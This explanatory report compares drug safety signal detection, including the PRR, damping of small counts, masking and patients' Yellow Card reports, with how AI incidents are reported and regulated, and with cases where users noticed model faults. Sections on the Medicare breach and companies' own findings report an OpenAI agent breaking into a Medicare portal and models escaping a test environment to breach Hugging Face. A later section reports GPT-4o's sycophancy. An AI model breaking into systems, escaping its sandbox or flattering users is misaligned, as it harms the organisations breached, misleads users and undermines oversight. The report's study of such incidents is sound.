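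In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the PRR on the Yellow Card database and proposed that a signal should have at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little under 5% of the time, and the value for rifabutin is 22,740.

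Another common rule, which the EMA used when it tested its own system, requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR that lies entirely above 1. The rifabutin interval runs from about 494 to 695. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists both rules and notes that some researchers ask for five reports. A drug-reaction pair that passes gets a flag, which only means that somebody should look into it.

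Some kinds of under-reporting don't change the ROR. If doctors report only one in 20 cases of uveitis, whatever the drug, a and c shrink by the same factor, which cancels out. The same happens with a and b if doctors seldom report any reaction to a particular drug. But the ROR will be too low if doctors under-report one particular reaction to one particular product, as some did when they attributed mesh patients' pain to the menopause. If doctors are half as likely to report that pain as pain after other treatments, the ROR falls to half its true value.

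The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would probably have helped with valproate and spina bifida. The UK regulator could not calculate a rate from its 26 reports, but a PRR doesn't require one, and people report spina bifida with few other drugs. The method could not have found the developmental harm unless people had reported it.

### Damping small counts

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when the expected number is tiny. The MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality* shows how to calculate the expected number, using a database of 100 reports, of which 20 concern paracetamol and 10 concern rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 100 × 20/100 × 10/100 = 2 reports of them together. If there are eight, the ratio is 4.

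Now suppose a much larger database covers 1,000 drugs and 1,000 reactions, or a million pairs, and we expect 0.1 reports for each pair. About 155 pairs will have three or more reports by chance alone. Each will have a ratio of at least 30, so a list ranked by ratio would put them above real harms with hundreds of reports and a ratio of 5.

Agencies therefore damp the ratio, which means pulling it towards 1 when there is little data behind it. Researchers often do this with the information component, for example in *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug:

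information component = log2[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts has little effect unless the counts are small. The result is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no excess, 1 means twice as many reports as expected, and 2 means four times as many.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Damped ratio | Information component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
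| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 28.6 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 | 6.1 |

After damping, three reports where we expected 0.1 still look like roughly a sixfold excess, but they rank well below pairs with many reports. A real, well-reported harm still stands out. For rifabutin and uveitis, the expected count is about 0.07, and damping cuts the ratio of reported to expected cases from 556 to 72, which would still be near the top of any list.

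The MHRA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use a more elaborate version that uses the whole database to set the amount of damping. For established medicines, the MHRA flags serious reactions with three reports if the damped ratio reaches 2.5 and its cautious lower estimate reaches 1.8. Its statistical filters remove about 85% of drug-reaction pairs. Some reports get attention whatever the ratio, including those that involve a death, a child, or harm to a baby from a drug the parent took. The last of these rules would have covered both hormone pregnancy tests and valproate.

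### Checking again every month

Agencies repeat their calculations as new reports arrive. The EMA's guidance is based on tests that used monthly checks, and some agencies check more often for new medicines or during vaccination campaigns.

Repeated checking increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. If researchers run it again each time another equal batch of data arrives, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. With enough checks, a false alarm is almost certain. The chance would rise faster, to 40% after ten checks, if each check used only new data. Here each check includes all the earlier data, so its result tends to agree with the one before.

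Researchers can limit false alarms from repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% over ten checks, they can act only on a result that chance would produce about 1% of the time. But a real harm then takes longer to detect.

That calculation suits a study with one question and a planned end. An agency screens tens of thousands of pairs and never stops, so any fixed threshold will eventually produce false flags. Agencies can tolerate many of them because a flag only leads to someone reading reports. But reading takes time, and the EMA warns that very low thresholds produce too many flags to manage and leave fewer staff for the real ones. The EMA advises agencies that want fewer false flags to require more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a high ratio threshold could miss harms that raise the risk only modestly. It also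 notes that flags are less likely to be right the longer a drug has been on the market, so an agency might set different thresholds for old and new drugs.

### What the ratio cannot show

Like a count of reports, a PRR doesn't measure the rate of harm, because it leaves out how many people took the drug. A PRR near 1 also doesn't show that a drug is safe. For example, a drug might have 100 reports, ten of them about liver failure, and also cause a common rash. If 900 more people report the rash, liver failure drops from 10% of the drug's reports to 1%, although just as many people have it.

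A high ratio doesn't prove that a drug caused the harm either. People who take heart drugs have heart disease, so heart attacks will make up a large share of those drugs' reports even if the drugs prevent heart attacks.

Publicity can create a flag even when a drug is no more harmful than before. Suppose a drug has 200 reports, two of which mention hair loss, and hair loss also makes up 1% of reports on other drugs. The PRR is 1. A newspaper then runs a story about the drug and hair loss, and 20 more users who had lost hair send in reports. Now 22 of 220 reports mention it, and the PRR is 10. General publicity about a drug distorts the PRR less, because it tends to bring in reports of every kind and leave each reaction's share about the same. Reviewers can sometimes spot stimulated reporting by checking whether the rise began just after the story, or whether the new reports describe reactions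 from years ago. But a story can also prompt people to report a real harm for the first time, as the campaigns over mesh did, so timing alone is not a reason to dismiss the reports.

A large number of reports about one product can also hide a signal for another, which specialists call masking. Suppose a small drug has 100 reports, four of which mention blood clots, while all other drugs have 10,000 reports between them, 100 of which mention clots. The small drug's PRR is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. Then a widely discussed new product adds 5,000 reports, 1,000 of which mention clots. The background share rises to 1,100 out of 15,000, or 7.3%, and the small drug's PRR falls to about 0.5. It is no longer flagged, even though its own reports have not changed.

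Masking became a practical problem in 2021, when the MHRA received about 425,000 reports on Covid-19 vaccines and about 64,000 on everything else. The MHRA compares vaccines mainly with other vaccines, partly to avoid masking and partly because vaccinated people are generally healthier than patients taking medicines. According to CIOMS, masking is a particular risk in a drug company's own database, which covers fewer products than a regulator's. The same would apply to complaints held by a single AI company.

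### How often the flags are real

Evans and colleagues tested their method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. Between 1996 and 1998 it flagged 481 drug-reaction pairs. Of these, 70% were already known reactions to the drug, 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation.

The 70% of flagged pairs that were known reactions are good evidence that the method picks up real harms. They are weaker evidence of its value to a regulator, because doctors already knew about those reactions and may have reported them more as a result. The 17%, about 82 pairs, are more useful to a regulator, but they were open questions rather than confirmed discoveries. The 13% figure for misleading flags is probably too low, since the drug may not have caused the reaction in some of those 82 pairs either.

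According to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, disproportionality screening can detect problems years earlier than manual review. An EMA study, described in Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier*, concluded that combining screening with routine methods gave the best results. However, the EMA was evaluating its own system, and the results of any such test depend on which known reactions the researchers choose. If they choose harms that became known through spontaneous reports, screening will look better than it would for a harm like valproate's effect on development, which hardly shows in the reports.

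### Reading the cases and testing the suspicion

After screening, reviewers read the reports and look for details that make a case strong, such as timing. Sometimes they can spot a possible signal without statistics. CIOMS describes the "striking case" method, in which a safety specialist notices one unusual, well-documented report as it comes in, though most strong suspicions rest on a series of similar cases. At the MHRA, staff review all fatal and serious reports from the previous week. Meeting attendees then decide whether to close each possible signal or open a file on it, and they give each open one a priority that determines how quickly staff must reach an outcome.

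The last step is to look for data that include the number of people who took the drug. For example, the Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton uses prescriptions to identify the first users of a new drug, usually 10,000 or more people. It then asks their GPs what has happened to them since, whether or not the GP suspects the drug was the cause. By 2010 it had collected more than a million completed forms.

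These studies usually have no group of untreated people, so researchers compare the first month of each drug's use with the next five. Suppose 10,000 people start a drug, and 60 have dizziness in the first month, then an average of 20 a month after that. The 40 extra cases in the first month, or four per 1,000 users, suggest that the drug causes dizziness early on. This comparison can't detect harms that take years to appear, and the studies are too small to detect rare ones.

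Health records and insurance claims cover far more people, and researchers can use them to compare how often a health problem occurs in people who took a drug and in people who didn't. But these sources contain only what someone recorded. When a GP wrote "menopause" in the notes of a woman with mesh complications, researchers could not identify them from her records.

### What patients' reports add

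Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, examined 26,129 reports from the first two years in which the Yellow Card scheme accepted patients' reports. About a fifth came from patients and the rest from health professionals. They compared the two groups, ran the statistical screen with and without the patients' reports, and analysed the wording of several hundred reports.

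Only 4,340 pairs of drug and reaction, about 11% of the total, appeared in both patients' and professionals' reports. The screen flagged 3.9% of the patients' pairs and 6.7% of the professionals' pairs. Patients sent a quarter as many reports, spread over many pairs, and a pair with one or two reports can't easily produce a flag, so the lower rate doesn't show that patients are less reliable. Professionals' flags more often concerned serious reactions (48% against 28.5%).

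Combining the patients' and professionals' reports produced 508 flags that neither set had produced alone, and removed 186 that the professionals' reports had produced. A flag can disappear because patients report many other reactions to the same drug, which makes the flagged reaction a smaller share of the drug's reports. For serious reactions missing from the official product information, the combined set gained 47 flags and lost eight.

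Adding patients' reports was probably worthwhile, but the flags were not confirmed harms, and nobody can tell from the totals whether the 47 gained were better than the eight lost. An agency could avoid the losses by screening professionals' reports alone as well as the combined set, though it would then have more flags to check. The EMA similarly found that, in large databases, screening separately by age group or region worked better than screening everything together.

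The clearest gain from patients' reports was detail. Patients' descriptions had a median length of 45 words, against 15 for professionals'. Nearly half of patients' reports mentioned the effect on the person's life, compared with 12% of professionals' reports. Patients also often gave information that makes a single report stronger. Of the patients, 61% said that the reaction followed taking the drug, 26% that it improved when they stopped, and 7% that it came back when they restarted. When the researchers judged a sample of individual reports, they rated most as "possible" drug reactions, whether patients or professionals had sent them.

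Patients' reports came after a median of 104 days, compared with 28 for those from healthcare professionals, although most of the patients' reports lacked the date. Only 8.5% of 2,028 adults surveyed in Great Britain in January 2009 had heard of the scheme. A systematic review, *Patient versus healthcare professional spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting* (2012), concluded that the true value of patients' reports would remain unknown without more comparisons of this kind.

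### Bigger databases and software that reads

The FDA used to keep adverse event reports in seven separate databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year. On 11 March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. According to the FDA (2026), the system started with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and medical devices were due to join by the end of May. The agency now publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch did not change what companies have to report.

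Faster publication should help patients who want to know whether anyone else has had the same problem. But a single database will still miss harms that nobody reported, and the public will see the number of reports without knowing how many people took the drug. News coverage of a count that looks alarming may prompt more reports, raising the count further.

Agencies have also started to use language models on the reports. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a tool, Elsa, and listed summarising adverse event reports among its uses. Such software could save a lot of time on coding, matching duplicates and sorting long accounts by urgency, but it may leave out the detail that matters. If a patient writes 300 words about a rash and mentions once that it came back when she restarted the tablets, a summary that omits this loses the strongest evidence in the report. An agency can check how often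 this happens by having staff read a random sample of the reports that the software ranked low.

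## Where does a complaint about an AI system go today?

A UK patient who suspects that a medicine has harmed her can submit a Yellow Card report, and staff at one agency will compare it with other reports about the same drug. The UK has no equivalent for AI. Someone harmed by a chatbot has at least six places to complain, most of which handle only one kind of complaint.

Suppose a woman in Leeds who takes valproate for epilepsy finds out that she is pregnant and asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do. It correctly answers that valproate can harm babies, but it also tells her to stop taking it immediately, which is dangerous. Two days later she has a seizure and breaks her wrist.

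### Six places to complain

The quickest option is the thumbs-down button under the chatbot's answer. The provider gets her rating, usually with the conversation attached, so it can read exactly what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than most Yellow Cards contain. Its staff may use the rating to correct a fault or train a later model, but she will probably never hear what they did with it, and no regulator sees it. The button also suits people who dislike an answer straight away. This answer looked helpful when she read it, so she would have to go back to an old conversation to mark it as harmful.

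Data protection regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office in the UK, deal with the misuse of personal data. The regulator might act if the chatbot had revealed her medical history or invented facts about her. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his children. Bad medical advice that makes no false statement about anyone is not obviously a data protection matter.

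Consumer regulators look for unfair or misleading business practices. In the UK, she would normally start with Citizens Advice, which passes reports to local Trading Standards officers. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies, but it does not resolve individual complaints. Her case would be strongest if the provider had advertised the chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice.

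The MHRA accepts Yellow Cards about medical devices, which include some software. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends mostly on the purpose its maker gives it. A symptom checker usually counts and a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't, although people ask both the same questions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the US FDA had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental health disorder by May 2026, and that people use general-purpose ones as health tools by default. The woman could still send a Yellow Card about valproate. Staff would probably code it as a seizure after stopping the drug, and the chatbot would appear only in her description, if she mentioned it.

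She could also submit her case to a public database such as the AI Incident Database, or tell a journalist. The two routes are connected because the database builds its entries mainly from news reports.

Finally, she could sue. A court can order a company to hand over its records and pay compensation, and bereaved families have brought wrongful death cases alleging that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. But a lawsuit is expensive and takes years, so few lawyers would take a case over a broken wrist. It also resolves only one dispute, and the parties may settle before any evidence becomes public.

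If she lived in Dublin, she would have one more option. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority that enforces it. For chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, including most of the famous ones, that authority is now the European Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the office respond to a complaint by demanding information or inspecting the company's premises. But the complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, and one bad answer is not clearly a breach.

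### What the public databases hold

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident broadly, as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. The AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near misses. The seizure in Leeds would count under both definitions.

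In 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for incident reports. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the criteria cover how people were using the system, how autonomously it was working, whether it was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and which groups suffered harm. The framework makes reports easier to compare, but governments and companies can choose whether to adopt it, and it doesn't require anyone to send a report.

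The OECD finds incidents for its monitor by scanning reputable news outlets. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also take submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard to encourage more of them. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues conclude that these databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. They hold too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread ones.

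Suppose, for example, that in one year a chatbot contributes to 10 deaths and worsens 10,000 people's anxiety. If newspapers cover half of the deaths and one in 5,000 of the anxiety cases, a database that relies on them will hold five deaths and two cases of anxiety. Anyone who took the database at face value would conclude that the chatbot contributes to deaths more often than it worsens anxiety.

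Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users seeking support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they estimated how many harmful conversations the entries represented, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases and three described safety tests. The other three combined many cases from sources such as a warning from the American Psychological Association and a statement by OpenAI about its users. Those three probably account for nearly all of the increase in the estimate. The harm may well have grown too, but the database can't show by how much, because one company statement can add more conversations to the estimate than all the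 news stories combined.

### Who has to report

The laws on AI incidents put the duty to report on companies. The main ones are:

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | A national authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
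| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
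| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours | The state |

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have not taken effect. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, the duty seems to apply to almost nothing. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

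Companies also lack final guidance. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, under the draft, companies would have to report infringements of fundamental rights only if they are large-scale and significant. In August 2026 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft.

Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. Their providers come under Article 55 if the underlying model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Article 55 took effect in August 2025, and a year later the AI Office gained the power to fine companies that break it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Yellow Card scheme started from a similar principle in 1964.

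A voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news stories, social media and public databases, and to tell users where to report them. Of these schemes, this comes closest to a duty to listen to the public, but providers decide which complaints amount to serious incidents. The deadlines also start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a thumbs-down that nobody reads doesn't trigger them.

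California's law is narrower, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel that both developers and the public can use. The public can use it only to report critical safety incidents, and few people outside a company would know about some of these, such as a model deceiving its developer.

Little of this information will reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different authorities, that no one is required to combine or publish them, and that neither US state requires public disclosure of individual incidents. California's office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

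Researchers disagree about which other places require reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted China and the EU as the only two jurisdictions with mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues list the EU, California and New York, and found no others by May 2026. California and New York passed their laws after July 2025, which explains part of the difference. Whether China has an incident mandate depends on the definition. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the authorities and run a complaints channel for the public. Because the reporting duty mainly covers unlawful content, a provider may have to report a forbidden political statement but not necessarily a user's seizure that followed bad advice.

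Some older laws that aren't about AI still cover it. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents, including those caused by software. In California, operators of companion chatbots will have to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to any of the users.

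### Harms too slow or too small to report

The choice of definition decides whether anyone has to report a harm. On a plain reading of the definitions, four invented cases would come out like this:

| Case | EU: serious incident? | California: critical safety incident? | OECD: AI incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No | Yes |
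| The woman in Leeds has a seizure and breaks her wrist | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Over nine months, a user drops his friends, stops sleeping and loses his job | Probably not | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
| A chatbot's wrong advice about a tax form costs 200,000 people £40 each | Probably not | No | Yes |

California's law does not cover even a suicide because it targets catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The tax advice would cost users £8 million in total, around a hundredth of the damage threshold.

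In the EU, the tax case depends on whether the authorities count the 200,000 losses of £40 as one incident or as 200,000 separate ones. The combined loss looks like serious harm to property, but a single £40 loss is not. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people is an open problem.

The man's nine-month decline is hard to report. The Commission's draft template has fields for an incident's start and end dates, but no single conversation caused the decline. He may also have been unhappy before he started using the chatbot, just as valproate patients had epilepsy before they took the drug. His family could tell a regulator what changed and roughly when, but they couldn't establish the cause from his case alone.

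Keeping mandatory reporting narrow makes sense because a provider with hundreds of millions of users could overwhelm the AI Office within a week if it had to report every complaint. Very low thresholds overwhelm staff at drug agencies in the same way. But the laws leave harms below their definitions to voluntary databases. These databases rely on journalists, who are unlikely to write about someone losing £40. The same system would probably have missed valproate's effect on children's development, which was slow, common and hard to date.

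### The Medicare breach

In 2026, an incident in Australia tested how quickly an AI provider would tell the people affected when it held nearly all the evidence. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

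OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

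The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that collects press coverage of the breach, reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could send a detailed account, and that it accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The UK's medicines committee gave a similar reason in 1974 for not telling manufacturers about its interim results on hormone pregnancy tests. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. His complaint was fair, since Services Australia needed only four days to confirm the weakness once its staff had read the email.

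None of the laws in the first table seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia, which has no dedicated AI law and plans to introduce one in 2027. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the news forward by two weeks, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody at the company knew there was anything to report.

### What the companies found themselves

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases and found the earlier Medicare breach.

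On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first to appear under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical", although it had taken months to discover or disclose them. That brought the published total to 19, most of them from May or June.

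Publishing the list was useful, and no law required OpenAI to make most of it public. But the company chose what to look for, how to rate it and when to publish, and outsiders cannot tell what share of its incidents the 19 represent. The European Commission apparently can't either, since in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had already told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

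OpenAI found most of these incidents itself, and users found few if any. This is little evidence of how observant users are, because many of the agents were working inside OpenAI's own tests and training runs, where there were no customers to notice anything. Outsiders could be quicker when the agents reached them. Hugging Face detected its breach and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

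Automatic monitoring misses many faults, even ordinary technical ones. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share is probably higher for harm caused by advice, because bad advice looks like any other conversation, whereas a break-in leaves unusual activity in the logs. OpenAI could search billions of agent runs for signs of hacking, but a provider that searched the Leeds woman's chat would find a question about valproate, a confident answer and perhaps a thank-you, with no record of the seizure two days later.

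## What have users noticed about AI models before the companies' measurements did?

Unlike the seizure in Leeds, some faults are visible in the chatbot's answers, yet users have noticed several of them before the provider's tests detected them. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because both companies have published accounts of what went wrong.

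### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. One user objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted the line "You are divine and chosen" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fed people's doubts and anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

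The flattery came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them in several ways, and adjusts the model to write more answers like those that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

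Before release, the updated model did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of those tests measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a trial in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. It compared thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the model, so users' approval didn't show that its answers were better.

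Suppose that in such a test the flattering version raises approval from 70% to 74% of conversations, but encourages somebody to do something dangerous in one conversation in 1,000. That person may well give the answer a thumbs-up, and the test would then record a four-point improvement and no harm. Trials of mesh tape missed women's pain in much the same way.

The first warning came from OpenAI's own staff. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand reported that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and none of them identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because its measurements looked good, a decision it later called wrong.

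The company could have delayed the update for a week while the experts collected examples of what bothered them. Their unease was weak evidence, and a company that cancelled every launch that bothered somebody would release very little, but a short delay to a routine update would have done little harm.

After the launch, OpenAI needed only two days of early feedback to decide, by Sunday 27 April, that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

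### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025 some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual grumbling, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, engineers found three separate faults:

- From 5 August, some requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic shared out traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
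- From 25 August, a mistake in the settings of some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- At about the same time, a software update exposed a bug that sometimes stopped the model from considering the likeliest next word.

The misrouted requests went unnoticed at first because they produced so few faulty answers. Suppose users dislike 5% of normal answers and 50% of faulty ones. When 0.8% of answers are faulty, users dislike about 5.4% of all answers, which could be normal weekly variation. When 16% are faulty, they dislike about 12%, which is clearly abnormal. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change it had made that day.

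Some users were affected far more than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. If 1,000 people each sent 100 requests and 0.8% went to the wrong server, nearly all of those 800 requests could belong to eight people. Those eight would find Claude useless, while the other 992 would truthfully say it was fine. The surgeon who told a patient that she was the only one complaining may likewise have been speaking truthfully from experience.

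Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it can still pass a test that checks only the end result. The company's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. Users who complained therefore alerted Anthropic to a problem and also let an engineer look at the conversation.

The misrouting lasted 30 days before Anthropic corrected it for most users on 4 September. User reports also helped to show how far the word-choice bug had spread. Anthropic reversed the faulty update for one model on 4 September, then noticed complaints about another model, Opus 3, that were consistent with the same bug. It reversed the update for Opus 3 on 12 September, and its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that Opus 3 was added that day.

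### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but six months later users again noticed a problem before the company did. They said Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

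Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| What Anthropic changed | Why | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model think less by default | Long delays made the tool seem frozen | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| Cleared the model's old reasoning when a user returned after an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later step | To reduce delays | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
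| Told the model to keep its answers very short | The newest model was wordy | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but at first they could not reproduce the problem, either in their own use or in tests. Many used a different version from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments made the memory bug harder to find. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation and removed the instruction as soon as one showed a 3% drop in performance.

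The reduction in thinking was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic had measured the loss before launch. Its tests showed slightly less intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks. It judged that users would accept this tradeoff, but many didn't. Better tests would not have settled the disagreement, which was over how much a small loss of quality matters to people trying to get work done. Users know that better than the company does.

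Anthropic said it could find and fix the faults because people had sent feedback through the tool or posted examples that others could reproduce. It now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

### Complaints that were wrong, and some that nobody settled

Users can correctly notice that a model has got worse but be wrong about why. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) notes that some users accused Anthropic of lowering quality deliberately in 2025. The company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this, but the faults the company found are enough to explain the complaints.

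Anthropic thought the word-choice bug might also have affected Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there after a long investigation. It reversed the update for that model anyway, which was sensible because doing so had almost no downside. A regulator could seldom withdraw a drug so easily on the same evidence.

In 2026 Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, had none of the Claude Code faults, so anyone who thought the API had also declined that spring was probably noticing something else.

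Nobody outside the companies knows how often such complaints are mistaken. Companies usually publish an account only after finding a fault, and neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the number of complaints the company investigated without finding one.

Chance alone must produce many false reports that a model has got worse. Suppose a million people each give a model ten tasks a week, and its failure rate stays at 20%. In any given week, about 33,000 of them will see it fail at least half their tasks. To them, the model will seem to have suddenly become more than twice as bad. Some will post about it and find others who had the same experience.

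As with drugs, reports of a rare problem are stronger evidence than reports of a common one, so a handful of complaints about Thai words in English answers is strong evidence of a fault. Users report every day that a model feels less intelligent, even when it hasn't changed, so this complaint is informative only when many people start making it about the same product at the same time.

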